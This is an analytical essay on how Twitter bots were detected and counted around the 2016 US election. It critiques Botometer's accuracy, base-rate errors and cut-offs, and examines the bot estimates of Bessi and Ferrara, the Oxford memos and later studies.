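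Devin Gaffney and Alexander Furnas, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether Mitt Romney's new followers were real by counting how many followers each one had. They reasoned that real users usually have some friends or acquaintances who follow them, while people have little reason to follow a fake account. Science News reports that nearly 27% of Romney's new followers had one follower or none, compared with about 10% in a sample of accounts that followed similarly popular users. According to The Aperiodical's *Gaffe Theory* (2012), the two researchers ran the same test on Barack Obama's new followers and found no significant difference from the comparison group.

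The headline of their Atlantic article put the probability that Romney's new followers were "just normal users" at 0%. The test ruled out that a group of ordinary users would differ so much from the comparison group by chance, but it did not show that all the new followers were fake. A gap between 27% and 10% could arise even if only about a fifth of them were. The size of the jump is stronger evidence, because at his usual rate Romney would have gained at most 10,000 followers in two days, which leaves more than 130,000 unexplained.

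The security firm Barracuda Labs examined the 116,922 accounts that began following Romney on 21 July. Little Green Footballs' *New Report*, a blog post on the firm's findings, reports that a quarter of these accounts were less than four days old and that 23% had never tweeted. According to the post's headline, 15% of Romney's followers were "paid fakes". That is roughly the share if every follower gained that day is counted as bought, but some of them must have been real.

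Nobody established who was responsible. Romney's campaign said it was as puzzled as everyone else, according to The Week's *Is Romney buying Twitter followers?*. Anyone can buy followers for someone else's account, and Slate's *Mitt Romney fake Twitter followers* (2012) discusses the theory that an Obama supporter bought them to embarrass him. People hostile to Romney soon joked under the hashtag #morefakemitt that bots were following the candidate they had most in common with.

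In an article quoted by Wellesley College, Metaxas and Mustafaraj warn that a changed follower count can alter how popular a candidate seems. That is plausible, but Romney was unlikely to benefit much because he still looked far less popular on Twitter than Obama after his follower count jumped. Benton Institute's *Fake followers newest ploy, accusation in politics* puts Romney's total after the jump at 814,000 and Obama's at more than 18 million.

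Followers of this kind also spread no messages unless somebody makes them tweet, but they inflate estimates of exposure. After the jump in Romney's follower count, each of his tweets went to 141,000 more feeds, most of which probably nobody was reading.

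## How software labels an account as a bot and how often it errs

In 2010, researchers could examine suspicious accounts one at a time. The 2016 presidential election involved far too many accounts for that, so most researchers used software to identify bots. They usually chose BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which the Indiana University group behind Truthy released in May 2014. By July 2020, a Google Scholar search for the two names returned 918 results, according to *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020). The accuracy of published bot counts for the 2016 election depends heavily on whether such software labels accounts correctly.

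### How BotOrNot scored an account

*BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the original system. A user entered a Twitter username, and the program downloaded up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. From these and the account's profile, it calculated 1,150 numbers, called features. Some features were simple, such as the age of the account, the number of digits in its username and whether it still had the default picture. Others described the time between tweets, the mix of nouns and verbs, the emotional tone of the words, or the popularity of the people the account retweeted.

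Like Truthy's classifier, the program learned from labelled examples, in this case thousands of accounts marked "bot" or "human". From these it built decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no questions that separate bots from humans. Each tree classifies a new account as one or the other, and the bot score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot. With 100 trees, a score of 0.3 means that 30 of them classified the account as a bot. Yang and colleagues found in 2019 that users often misread such a score as a 30% chance that the account is a bot, or as meaning that the account is 30% automated.

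The labels came from two main sources. The first version of the software learned from about 15,000 "bots" that other researchers had caught from December 2009 onwards using honeypots. These were accounts set up to post meaningless messages, on the assumption that only bots would follow them. Davis and colleagues call the accounts caught this way "manually verified social bots". Gallwitz and Kreil object that the researchers who caught them called them "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated. Some could have been people sending spam by hand.

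In May 2016, the developers released a second version, which was also trained on newer accounts. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) explain in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that they and four volunteers labelled 3,000 Twitter profiles as human, bot or undecided, taking a little over half a minute per account. The labellers had examples to go by but no precise rules. When two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. The second version was in use during the 2016 campaign and remained so until May 2018.

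### What the reported 94% means

Varol and colleagues reported an area under the curve of 0.94 for the retrained system, which means that a bot picked at random from the labelled accounts had a 94% chance of getting a higher bot score than a human picked at random. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The curve plots the share of bots caught against the share of humans wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off.

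The figure of 0.94 describes how well the program ranks accounts before anyone has decided which scores count as a bot, so it does not mean that 94% of accounts were labelled correctly. At the best cut-off Varol and colleagues could find, the program wrongly flagged 15% of the human accounts and missed 11% of the bots. These error rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately sampled accounts across the whole range of scores, including many difficult ones.

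The 0.94 also comes from testing on the same kinds of accounts the program had learned from. The first version scored 0.95 on honeypot accounts but only 0.85 on the newer, hand-labelled ones. Davis and colleagues had warned in their original paper that 0.95 probably overstated current performance because the training data was old. Adding the newer accounts to the training data brought the score back up, but another new kind of bot would presumably have lowered it again.

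### Cut-offs and posting limits

To count bots, a researcher has to turn the score into a yes or no. The most common cut-off is 0.5, according to *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial by the developers Yang, Ferrara and Menczer. But Pew Research Center used 0.43 in its 2018 study of who tweets links to popular websites, and Keller and Klinger used 0.76 for followers of German political parties. In the version of the software that ran in 2016, most scores fell near the middle of the scale, so moving the cut-off slightly could switch many accounts from human to bot or the reverse.

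A much simpler method is to count tweets. Howard, Kollanyi and Woolley at the Oxford Internet Institute treated 50 tweets a day as the sign of an automated account. Anyone can understand this rule, and anyone with the saved tweets can apply it again. It would have flagged @PeaceKaren_25, which averaged about 80 tweets a day in 2010.

The rule would also flag newspapers, and could flag people who tweet very often, such as the supersharers of 2020. The blogger Patrick Durusau calculated in 2018 that the New York Times account had averaged almost 79 tweets a day since 2007. But the rule misses any bot that posts slowly or not at all, including most purchased followers.

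Botometer can make the opposite mistake. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it gave high bot scores to accounts that had been inactive for months. Botometer could therefore label an abandoned account a bot when the Oxford rule would classify it as human.

### Why a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags

Suppose that 10,000 people and bots are tweeting about an election, and that 5% of the accounts are bots. A detector catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags only 5% of the humans, which is better than Varol and colleagues measured for false positives. The results would be as follows:

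| | Bots | Humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

In a sample of 10,000 accounts that includes 500 bots, a detector that catches 80% of bots and mislabels 5% of humans would flag 875 accounts. Only 400 of those, or 46%, would be bots, because the sample has 19 times as many humans as bots. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would put the share of bots at 8.75% instead of 5%. If the sample contained no bots, the detector would still flag 500 accounts.

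The proportion of bots in the discussion therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If 15% of the accounts were bots, a detector with the same error rates would flag 1,625 accounts, and 74% of those would be bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that it is circular to use such a tool to estimate how common bots are, because choosing the right cut-off requires already knowing how common they are. They add that a researcher can get almost any percentage by moving the cut-off.

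A simple count of flagged accounts includes false alarms, but researchers can in principle correct it if they know the detector's error rates. If a detector flags 8.75% of accounts, catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans, the true share of bots is (8.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 5%. The correction works only if the error rates are right for the accounts being studied. If the detector actually flagged 7% of humans but the researcher assumed 5%, the corrected estimate would be about 7.5%, one and a half times the true share. Researchers can learn the actual rates only by checking a sample of the accounts themselves, which few of the studies did.

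### Tests on known humans and known bots

One way to measure the errors is to score accounts already known to be human or automated. Gallwitz and Kreil did this for members of the US Congress in April 2018, and Botometer gave 47% of them a score above 0.5. It was still on its second version, which researchers were also using in autumn 2016. Politicians' accounts are unusual because they post many announcements and are often run by staff, so the 47% rate can't be assumed to apply to ordinary voters. Even so, the result is alarming for a tool used to study elections.

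By May 2019, after the release of the third version, the share of members of Congress that Botometer labelled as bots had fallen to 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. The developers did add 5,970 celebrity accounts to that version, but it is unclear from the published description whether these included members of Congress. In the 2019 tests, Botometer also labelled 12% of Nobel laureates and 17.7% of Reuters journalists as bots, and 60.7% of the bots listed on Botwiki, a site that collects real bots, as human.

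Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version more systematically. They assembled 4,134 accounts: members of Congress, members of the German parliament, bots (most of them self-declared), and accounts the developers had labelled by hand. They requested a score for every account each day from March to June 2019. These accounts should have been easy to classify, and some were in the training data.

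The area under the curve was 0.85 overall and 0.93 for telling members of Congress from bots, but only 0.76 for telling German politicians from German bots. The two researchers also resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the developers' upper estimate for Twitter as a whole. At a cut-off score of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and about 80% of the bots were not flagged.

These two kinds of error partly cancel out in a total. At those rates, the software would flag roughly 5,000 accounts in a sample of 100,000 that contained 15,000 bots. That total would be far too low, even though two fifths of the flagged accounts would not be bots. Whether an inaccurate detector exaggerates the number of bots therefore depends on the cut-off and on who is in the discussion.

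Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the declared bots scored above the 0.76 cut-off on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4% of the German politicians. A study that scored its accounts only once might have labeled different accounts as bots a week later.

Most of the bots in these tests were harmless and undisguised, but operators who want to deceive people have good reason to make their bots harder to detect. *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?* (2017) reports that BotOrNot's overall score identified none of the study's own test bots.

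### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Someone has to check the accounts a detector flagged to learn how it performs on an ordinary political discussion, because tests on politicians and declared bots can't show this. Gallwitz and Kreil asked for the lists of bots from several published studies, but most of the researchers would not share them.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, which had reported that 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same Botometer cut-off, a score of 0.76, they got 51.8% in May 2019. A change in Botometer is a likelier explanation than a fivefold increase in bots. Its third version rescaled the scores and spread them more evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.76 may no longer have meant what it did in 2017.

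The researchers took every 2,500th account from the 270,572 flagged followers, 109 in all, and examined each one's tweets, conversations and posting times. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was apparently enough for a score near the maximum. Six had posted a tweet through a game app, such as one for playing pool.

Adam Dunn's research team did share its list. The team had studied vaccine-related tweets and counted 197,971 bots among about 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil could examine 121 of them, and 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation. Many used their real names, including a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two were counted as vaccine bots because they had retweeted a message that mentioned vaccinations while appealing for a blood donor for a sick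 golden retriever. The other five accounts were partly or wholly automated, but none was spreading propaganda about vaccines.

In that study, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of all the accounts it scored, but about 96% of the accounts it labeled as bots were human. This is the base-rate problem again, because bots seem to have been very rare in the discussion.

Other researchers who checked flagged accounts had similar results. Gallwitz and Kreil cite two studies of tweets about Covid-19, and *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language study of fake news on Twitter, adds a more recent one:

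| Subject of the study | Flagged accounts checked | Found or suspected to be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccines, 2017 to 2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Masks during the pandemic | 29 | 0 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |
| People who spread fake news | 272 | 11 |

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that Botometer studies have investigated only false positives, and say they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 3% of the flagged followers, or some 7,000 accounts, being bots. Eleven more accounts from the vaccine list had disappeared before the researchers could examine them, and Twitter may have removed some of those for being bots. Even if all 11 were bots, bots would make up only 16 of the 132 accounts, or 12%.

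Manual checks can also miss a well-disguised bot. But Gallwitz and Kreil traced many of the vaccine accounts to identifiable people, which is much better evidence that an account is human than a quick look at its profile.

None of these checks covered the 2016 US election, where the share of bots may have been higher. But they suggest that scores above a cut-off are weak evidence that accounts were bots if nobody has examined the accounts themselves.

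### What the programs learned from their training data

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, offer an explanation for why detectors do well in their developers' tests but much worse elsewhere. They tried to separate the bots from the humans in the public collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to build and test detectors, using only a few yes-or-no questions.

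In one of the most popular collections of labeled accounts, a program that checked only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98% of the accounts correctly, almost as many as the best neural network. The check worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted that word. The program's accuracy depended on how the researchers had gathered the human accounts, which doesn't help identify bots in general.

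The honeypot accounts that Botometer was first trained on have a similar weakness. Two levels of questions separate them from the humans with 91% accuracy, and one of the important questions is when the account was created. Twitter's users and staff got rid of spammers quickly, so few of the spam accounts in the collection were more than a month old when the researchers began catching them. Botometer uses account age as a feature, so the 2016 version may have treated some new users as suspicious simply because they were new, though Hays and colleagues did not test this.

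They then trained programs on one collection and tested them on another. Most did no better than guessing. The exceptions mostly involved collections that shared accounts or that the same research group had put together. Training on every collection except one, then testing on the one left out, helped little. For example, when they left out twibot-2020, accuracy with bots and humans weighted equally was 78% on accounts from the collections used in training and 55% on accounts from twibot-2020, where guessing would give 50%.

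These programs used at most four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, so they are not a direct test of Botometer, which uses a thousand or more. But when Yang and colleagues tested models with many more features in 2019, accuracy also generally fell on collections of accounts that the models had not been trained on. It fell less for human accounts than for bots.

Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three public bot-detection tools and found that their predictions differed significantly, as Hays and colleagues report. When two tools disagree about an account, either one of them is wrong or they define "bot" differently. Agreement is only weak evidence that the tools are right, because many detectors were trained on the same datasets.

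The human labels that detection software relies on may be biased by the labelers' own opinions. Hays and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to take an account for a bot if it expressed opinions they disagreed with. In an election study, such mistakes could make one candidate's supporters look more automated than the other's.

### How the developers responded

Botometer's developers had acknowledged several of these problems before their critics published. In 2019, Yang and colleagues wrote that researchers who ignore the rarity of bots overestimate how many there are. Botometer's third version therefore added a "complete automation probability", which uses Bayes' theorem to combine an account's score with an assumed share of bots in the population. Since bots are rare, an account needs stronger evidence to get a high probability.

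This solves the base-rate problem if the assumed share of bots is right. The developers assumed 15%, a number that Gallwitz and Kreil point out came from an earlier version of Botometer. It was also the top of Varol and colleagues' estimated range of 9% to 15%. In a discussion with far fewer bots, relying on the new figure would still flag too many people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested it at a cut-off of 0.25, which other researchers had used, and found that even in a sample that did contain 15% bots, 45% of the flagged accounts were human.

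Botometer's developers also disputed some of the alleged errors, suggesting that certain German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged at a threshold of 0.76 and found one whose account automatically reposted her Facebook posts. Most of the others had hardly been tweeting, so partial automation explains few of these flags.

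Retraining Botometer worked better. The fourth version, released in 2020, performed better overall, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it addressed part of their criticism. They still think that it is unclear what kind of bot the tool detects, that its training data is inadequate for languages other than English, and that its scores can change over time. They would use Botometer only as one step in an investigation that includes looking at the accounts, though they don't consider it a bad tool.

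The developers now give much the same advice. *Botometer 101* tells researchers to validate their cut-offs and warns that scores change. In their 2023 guide, Yang and colleagues say the most accurate method is to label a batch of accounts from the discussion being studied and train a detector on them, though they admit this is often not feasible. Researchers who follow this advice can answer most of the objections, but it cannot fix a 2016 study whose accounts nobody checked, and the improved versions of the software came too late for that year's research.

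More recent work has not restored confidence in the older labels. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, lists poor datasets, weak performance on new kinds of bots and platforms' restrictions on data sharing as continuing problems. Datasets have grown, and *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes one with nearly a million labelled accounts. But Hays and colleagues expect little improvement from adding more accounts that researchers have gathered and labelled with the same shortcuts. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analyses records of which accounts people asked Botometer to check. These records are useful evidence of people's suspicions even if Botometer's scores are wrong.

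### What can still be rechecked

Researchers now have practically no way to repeat the original scoring of 2016 accounts. Botometer worked from an account's latest tweets, so a surviving account would get a score based on what it posted later. Deleted accounts have no tweets to download, and X, formerly Twitter, no longer gives researchers free access to the tweets that remain.

Deletion can also prevent manual checks. Gallwitz and Kreil had only numerical identifiers for the 11 missing accounts on the vaccine list. Without usernames, they couldn't find the accounts in the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. A sceptic would most want to see the accounts that Twitter suspended as bots, but these are the hardest to recover.

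Researchers who saved the tweets in 2016 can still score the accounts with a method for archived tweets described in *Botometer 101*, or apply a posting limit, which requires only the tweets' dates. If the original scores survive, anyone who has them can try other cut-offs and see how much the bot count changes. People can also read the saved tweets and look for the kind of evidence that exposed the 2010 networks, such as accounts created minutes apart or one account that copied everything another posted.

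## Counts of bots in the 2016 election discussion

The best-known estimate is that 400,000 bots were tweeting about the 2016 presidential election. It comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016), published on 7 November, the day before the vote. Bessi and Ferrara estimated that bots made up nearly 15% of the accounts in the discussion and posted about 19% of the tweets. Other writers soon treated the estimate as a finding. For example, an article from the Social Science Research Council states that research "revealed" about 400,000 bots.

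Bessi and Ferrara had actually labelled 7,183 accounts as bots. The rest are an extrapolation.

### How 7,183 accounts became 400,000

In three periods between 16 September and 21 October 2016, Bessi and Ferrara searched Twitter every ten seconds for 23 hashtags and keywords about the election. They collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.78 million accounts. Twitter's query limits kept them from running BotOrNot on all of these accounts, so they ran it on the 50,000 that tweeted most. Those 50,000 were under 2% of the accounts but had posted 12.6 million tweets, about 60% of the total.

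BotOrNot gave 7,183 of the 50,000 a score above 0.5, and the researchers counted these as bots. They labelled 40,163 as human and left 2,654 undecided, either because the score was too close to the cut-off or because the account had disappeared. Two multiplications produced the published estimates:

- 7,183 is 14.4% of 50,000, and 14.4% of 2.78 million accounts is 400,000.
- The 7,183 accounts posted 2.33 million tweets, or 18.5% of the 12.6 million, and 18.5% of 20.7 million tweets is 3.8 million.

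Both steps assume that what held for the 50,000 most active accounts also held for the 2.73 million that nobody tested. Bessi and Ferrara say their sample gave them "sufficient statistical power" to extrapolate. But a large sample helps only if it resembles the population, and they chose these accounts for their unusually high activity.

Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DebateNight*, point out that BotOrNot uses activity as one of its features, so testing the most active accounts could exaggerate the share of bots. It could also understate the share, because later versions of the software often gave high scores to people who had tweeted once or stopped tweeting, and most of the untested accounts hardly tweeted.

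The total depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the untested accounts:

| Assumed share of bots among untested accounts | Total bots | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7,000 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 144,000 | 5% |
| 14.4% | 400,000 | 14.4% |
| 25% | 690,000 | 25% |

The extrapolation also implies an unusually low rate of tweeting for bots. About 392,000 of the 400,000 would be among the untested accounts, and together they would have posted 1.5 million tweets, an average of fewer than four each in five weeks. People who read about hundreds of thousands of bots distorting an election imagine much more active accounts.

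The estimate that bots posted 19% of the tweets depends less on the assumption about untested accounts, because the tested accounts wrote most of the tweets. Even if none of the untested accounts were bots, the 7,183 tested accounts classified as bots would still have posted 11% of the tweets collected.

Both estimates depend on whether the 7,183 accounts were bots. BotOrNot would flag 7,500 of 50,000 accounts even if all of them were human, at the 15% false positive rate that Varol and colleagues measured. The false positive rate for this group was probably lower, but nobody measured it. Bessi and Ferrara looked through the few hundred accounts with the highest scores, but report only that they found no recognisable organisations, such as news agencies.

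BotOrNot's labels seem to be a bigger problem than the sampling. According to Rizoiu and colleagues, Woolley and Guilbeault ran BotOrNot on a random sample of 157,504 accounts that had tweeted about the election, and it labeled more than 10% of them as bots. So if Bessi and Ferrara had been able to test every account, the software might well have given them a similar percentage, but that percentage could still have been wrong.

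The share of bots also varied from group to group. Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018), in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*, used the same search terms and cut-off to study accounts that had retweeted Russian trolls. These accounts tweeted heavily too, averaging about 350 election tweets each, but only 2,126 of the 34,160 with bot scores, or 6%, counted as bots. Shao and colleagues found about the same share in a random sample of accounts that shared links to low-credibility sources.

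### Bots for Trump and bots for Clinton

Bessi and Ferrara assigned an account to a candidate if a majority of its ten most common hashtags supported that candidate. They classified 1,867 bots as pro-Trump and 590 as pro-Clinton, a ratio of more than three to one.

Trump also had far more human supporters than Clinton among these accounts, 15,335 to 6,522. Bots made up 10.9% of his camp and 8.3% of hers. This difference is modest, so most of the three-to-one ratio of bots reflects the larger number of Trump supporters among the heaviest tweeters.

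About a third of the 7,183 accounts flagged as bots had an identifiable side, compared with 54% of humans. Many of the flagged accounts may have been spammers using popular hashtags, or people who tweeted about the election without campaigning for anyone.

The method can also assign an account to the wrong candidate, because it counts #trump as support for Trump and #hillary as support for Clinton, even though each candidate's opponents used these hashtags too. The paper's examples of tweets from pro-Trump bots include "#Hillary can't walk down the stairs by herself".

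### What the bots said about the candidates

Bessi and Ferrara measured the tone of the tweets with SentiStrength, a program that rates emotion in short texts. It gives each tweet a positive score from 1 to 5 and a negative score from 1 to 5, based mainly on its words. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives a result between −4 and +4. In earlier tests, the program rated positive emotion correctly 60.6% of the time and negative emotion correctly 72.8% of the time.

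By this measure, pro-Trump bots posted almost no negative tweets about Trump and produced "the most positive set of tweets in the entire dataset". Pro-Clinton bots posted roughly equal numbers of positive and negative tweets. The researchers warn that a stream of positive automated tweets could make support for a candidate look more widespread than it was, which would be astroturfing. They did not test whether anyone got this impression.

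A more basic problem is that the program rates how a tweet sounds rather than what its author thinks of the candidate. The hashtag #NeverHillary exists only to oppose Clinton, so nearly every tweet that uses it should count as negative towards her, but SentiStrength rated 204,418 of these tweets negative and 171,877 positive. The results for #NeverTrump were similar, with 118,661 negative and 105,906 positive.

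For example, a tweet that looks forward to a great Trump victory and ends with #NeverHillary contains many happy words. Sarcasm could have the same effect. One pro-Trump bot's tweet in the paper begins "Oh Goody" before claiming that Clinton wants open borders.

The reverse mistake probably explains another odd result. Bessi and Ferrara report that most of the negative tweets from Clinton's supporters were about Clinton herself. Supporters rarely attack their own candidate, but they do defend her in angry language. One pro-Clinton bot, for example, retweeted a complaint about "rampant gender bias and double standards against #Hillary".

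The scores therefore can't show how much of the bots' output praised Trump and how much attacked Clinton. To find that out, someone would have to read a sample of the tweets and record whether each one praises Trump or attacks Clinton.

### Retweets and replies

Humans retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other humans, but they replied to other humans roughly ten times as often as to bots. Bessi and Ferrara suggest that the bots were too simple to hold a conversation but very effective at spreading information.

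The result for replies may be partly circular, because mentions of an account affect its bot score. In a talk on the failings of bot research, Kreil (2019) reports that a later version of the software often mistook people for bots when nobody mentioned them. Some of the 7,183 accounts may have been classified as bots because people seldom replied to them.

The result for retweets is ambiguous for a different reason. Accounts labelled as bots could have been retweeted as often as people either because they were bots that passed as people or because they were people whom the software had mislabelled.

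Retweet counts also miss much of what these accounts did. Ten of the 13 bot tweets the paper prints are retweets, and Twitter credits any further retweets of those to the original author.

Bessi and Ferrara also looked at where bots sat in the retweet network. As they narrowed the network to more tightly connected groups of accounts, the share labelled as bots rose from about 3% to more than 12%, which they take as a sign that bots were becoming more central. But the share labelled as human also rose. The researchers had tested only the most active accounts, so most accounts on the edge of the network had no label. The 12% at the centre is no higher than the 14.4% among all tested accounts.

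### The Oxford memos

In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) called an account "highly automated" if it averaged at least 50 tweets a day, counting only tweets with the election hashtags they were following. Their main collection covers the nine days from 1 to 9 November, so an account needed at least 450 such tweets to qualify.

"Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election" classed accounts as highly automated if they averaged at least 50 tweets a day with election hashtags. Only 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts met this threshold, but they posted 17.9% of the 18.9 million tweets. The 20 most active accounts averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day each, which hardly anyone could do by hand.

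An account that tweets 60 times a day is much harder to classify. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing* recommends the 50-tweet standard as a starting point but notes that it sometimes flags prolific journalists. Kreil's examples of people who exceed it include the journalist Glenn Greenwald, at 50.2 tweets a day, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, at 142.2.

Kreil also tried the rule on 306,954 verified accounts, whose owners had proved their identity to Twitter. In nine days, 1.46% of them posted at least 450 tweets, compared with 0.11% of the accounts in the Oxford data. Kreil argues that the rule must be flawed if it finds a higher share of bots among verified users than in an election discussion.

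This comparison is unfair to the Oxford researchers. Kreil counted all of an account's tweets, while they counted only those with election hashtags, which is a much harder standard to meet. Verified accounts also include companies and news outlets, many of which openly automate their posts. Even so, Kollanyi and colleagues concede that "extremely active human users" might meet their standard and that some of the 4,160 accounts are probably not bots. They still refer to "political bot activity" in their conclusions.

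#### The 4:1 and 5:1 ratios

The memo on the election also summarises three earlier ones, each covering a televised debate between Trump and Clinton:

| | First debate | Second debate | Third debate | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump tweets per pro-Clinton tweet from highly automated accounts | 4.4 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Share of all tweets from highly automated accounts | 23.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 17.9% |

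The gap between the two sides widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by election day, as Kollanyi and colleagues write, but it had reached almost 7:1 in between.

The four collections are also hard to compare. Each debate collection covers only four days, so an account needed just 200 tweets to count as automated. Many more people could tweet 50 times a day for four days around a debate than for nine days in a row, which may partly explain why the automated share was lower in November. The researchers also changed their list of hashtags each time, and they warn readers about the differences.

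As in Bessi and Ferrara's data, Trump's side was larger. Around the election, 10.4 million tweets used only pro-Trump hashtags and 3.6 million used only pro-Clinton ones, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. Highly automated accounts posted 22.9% of the pro-Trump tweets and 13.6% of the pro-Clinton ones. The 5 to 1 ratio in automated tweets reflects both this higher rate of automation and the larger number of pro-Trump tweets.

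*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the First U.S. Presidential Debate* (Howard, 2016) describes a similar pattern in September, when automation accounted for about a third of pro-Trump traffic and a fifth of pro-Clinton traffic. It attributes the surge in tweets around the debate mostly to real users. Bessi and Ferrara found the same, with human tweets peaking at 60,000 to 80,000 an hour after debates and bot tweets at about 10,000.

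#### Did bots colonise Clinton's hashtags?

Kollanyi and colleagues also claim that pro-Trump campaigners "strategically colonized pro-Clinton hashtags", meaning the campaigners added those hashtags to pro-Trump tweets to reach Clinton's supporters. The researchers' evidence is that 81.9% of highly automated tweets around the election included a pro-Trump hashtag, up from about 67% during the debates.

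Most of the tweets in that 81.9% used only pro-Trump hashtags. The memo's figures imply that these made up about 70% of the highly automated tweets, while tweets that mixed hashtags from both camps made up about 9%. Less active accounts posted about three quarters of all the mixed tweets.

Accounts can also mix hashtags without a strategy. The researchers' lists count #Trump as pro-Trump and #Clinton as pro-Clinton, so any tweet with both hashtags falls into the mixed group. So does a Clinton supporter's tweet that combines #Trump with #NeverTrump. Some pro-Trump accounts probably tried to reach Clinton's supporters by mixing hashtags, but these numbers can't show how many.

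In the memo, the researchers also infer intent from the timing of tweets. Automated tweeting dropped after election day, which they take to mean that operators had switched off their bots. That is plausible, but people also had less reason to tweet #votetrump once the vote was over.

### Everyone who tweeted about the first debate

Rizoiu and colleagues ran BotOrNot on every account in their collection, so they didn't need to extrapolate. The collection contained 6.5 million tweets posted by 1.45 million accounts within two hours on the evening of the first debate. When they checked 100 of the accounts that scored above 0.5, they found several humans, so they raised the cut-off to 0.6. That left 17,561 accounts classified as bots, or 1.2% of the total.

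The cut-off probably explains much of the gap between this 1.2% and the 10% or more in Woolley and Guilbeault's random sample. Bessi and Ferrara wrote that a higher cut-off would make no significant difference to their results, which now looks doubtful. The 1.2% figure is also low because Rizoiu and colleagues collected the scores ten months after the debate, by which time Twitter had suspended 10,162 of the accounts. But even if all of those were bots, the share would rise only to 1.9%.

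Very few of the bots took a clear side. Judging by their hashtags, 250 were pro-Republican and 185 pro-Democrat, so 57% of the partisan bots were pro-Republican. The share was 55% among the partisan accounts with the lowest bot scores, which were the most likely to be human. With only 435 partisan bots, this two-point difference could easily be chance.

#### How influential the bots were

The study's main aim was to measure influence. Since Twitter's data doesn't show who passed a message to whom, Rizoiu and colleagues estimated the path of each message from the number of followers each person had and the time between tweets. Suppose Alice posts a tweet, Bob retweets it and then Carol retweets it. Carol could have got it from either of them. If Alice has 900 followers, Bob has 100 and they tweeted at almost the same moment, the estimated probability is 90% that Carol got it from Alice and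 10% that she got it from Bob. People who tweeted longer ago get less weight. The researchers considered every possible route a message could have taken and used the probabilities to estimate how many later retweets each account had led to.

By the researchers' measure, the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human, and the average pro-Republican bot was twice as influential as the average pro-Democrat one. They noted that while some bots were "very highly followed", most were "simply ignored". Bots had ten times as many followers as humans on average, but the median bot had only 190, compared with 253 for the median human.

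The few bots with large followings may not have been social bots. Rizoiu and colleagues knew that BotOrNot tends to give organisations high scores, but they kept such accounts because they were interested in automation of any kind. A news outlet that tweets automatically to a million followers would greatly raise the bots' average influence without deceiving anyone. The researchers also did not calculate the combined influence of all the bots, which clearly human accounts outnumbered 28 to 1.

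### Retweets of the candidates' own tweets

Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021), in *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, looked for "orchestrated" activity among accounts that had retweeted the candidates. This category is broader than automation because it could involve bots, trolls or both. They treated an account as suspicious if it had a high bot score, or if it had disappeared or become private within eight months of the election. Of the 196,375 accounts, about 11% had disappeared and 9.3% were protected, meaning only approved followers could read their tweets.

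Rizoiu and colleagues made the opposite assumption and counted protected accounts as ordinary people, reasoning that nobody who wants to broadcast a message would hide it. Neither team tested its assumption. In the debate data, which Rizoiu and colleagues scored in the same month, only 3.1% of accounts were protected, so the 9.3% looks high. But people who retweet candidates are more openly partisan than people who tweet about a debate, and they may have had more reason to make their accounts private afterwards.

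Waiting eight months may also have distorted the bot scores. Boichak and colleagues scored a set of German accounts during the country's 2017 election campaign and again 11 months later. The share counted as bots rose from 12% to 17%, probably because many people had stopped tweeting about politics.

The researchers sampled 25 tweets from each of four candidates, Trump, Clinton, Jill Stein and Gary Johnson. Some accounts had retweeted the same tweet more than once. This happened with all 25 of Trump's tweets, and for some of them up to 150 accounts did it. That is a small number compared with the 28,010 retweets that one of the sampled tweets received, and the tweets with the most retweets generally had the most repeaters.

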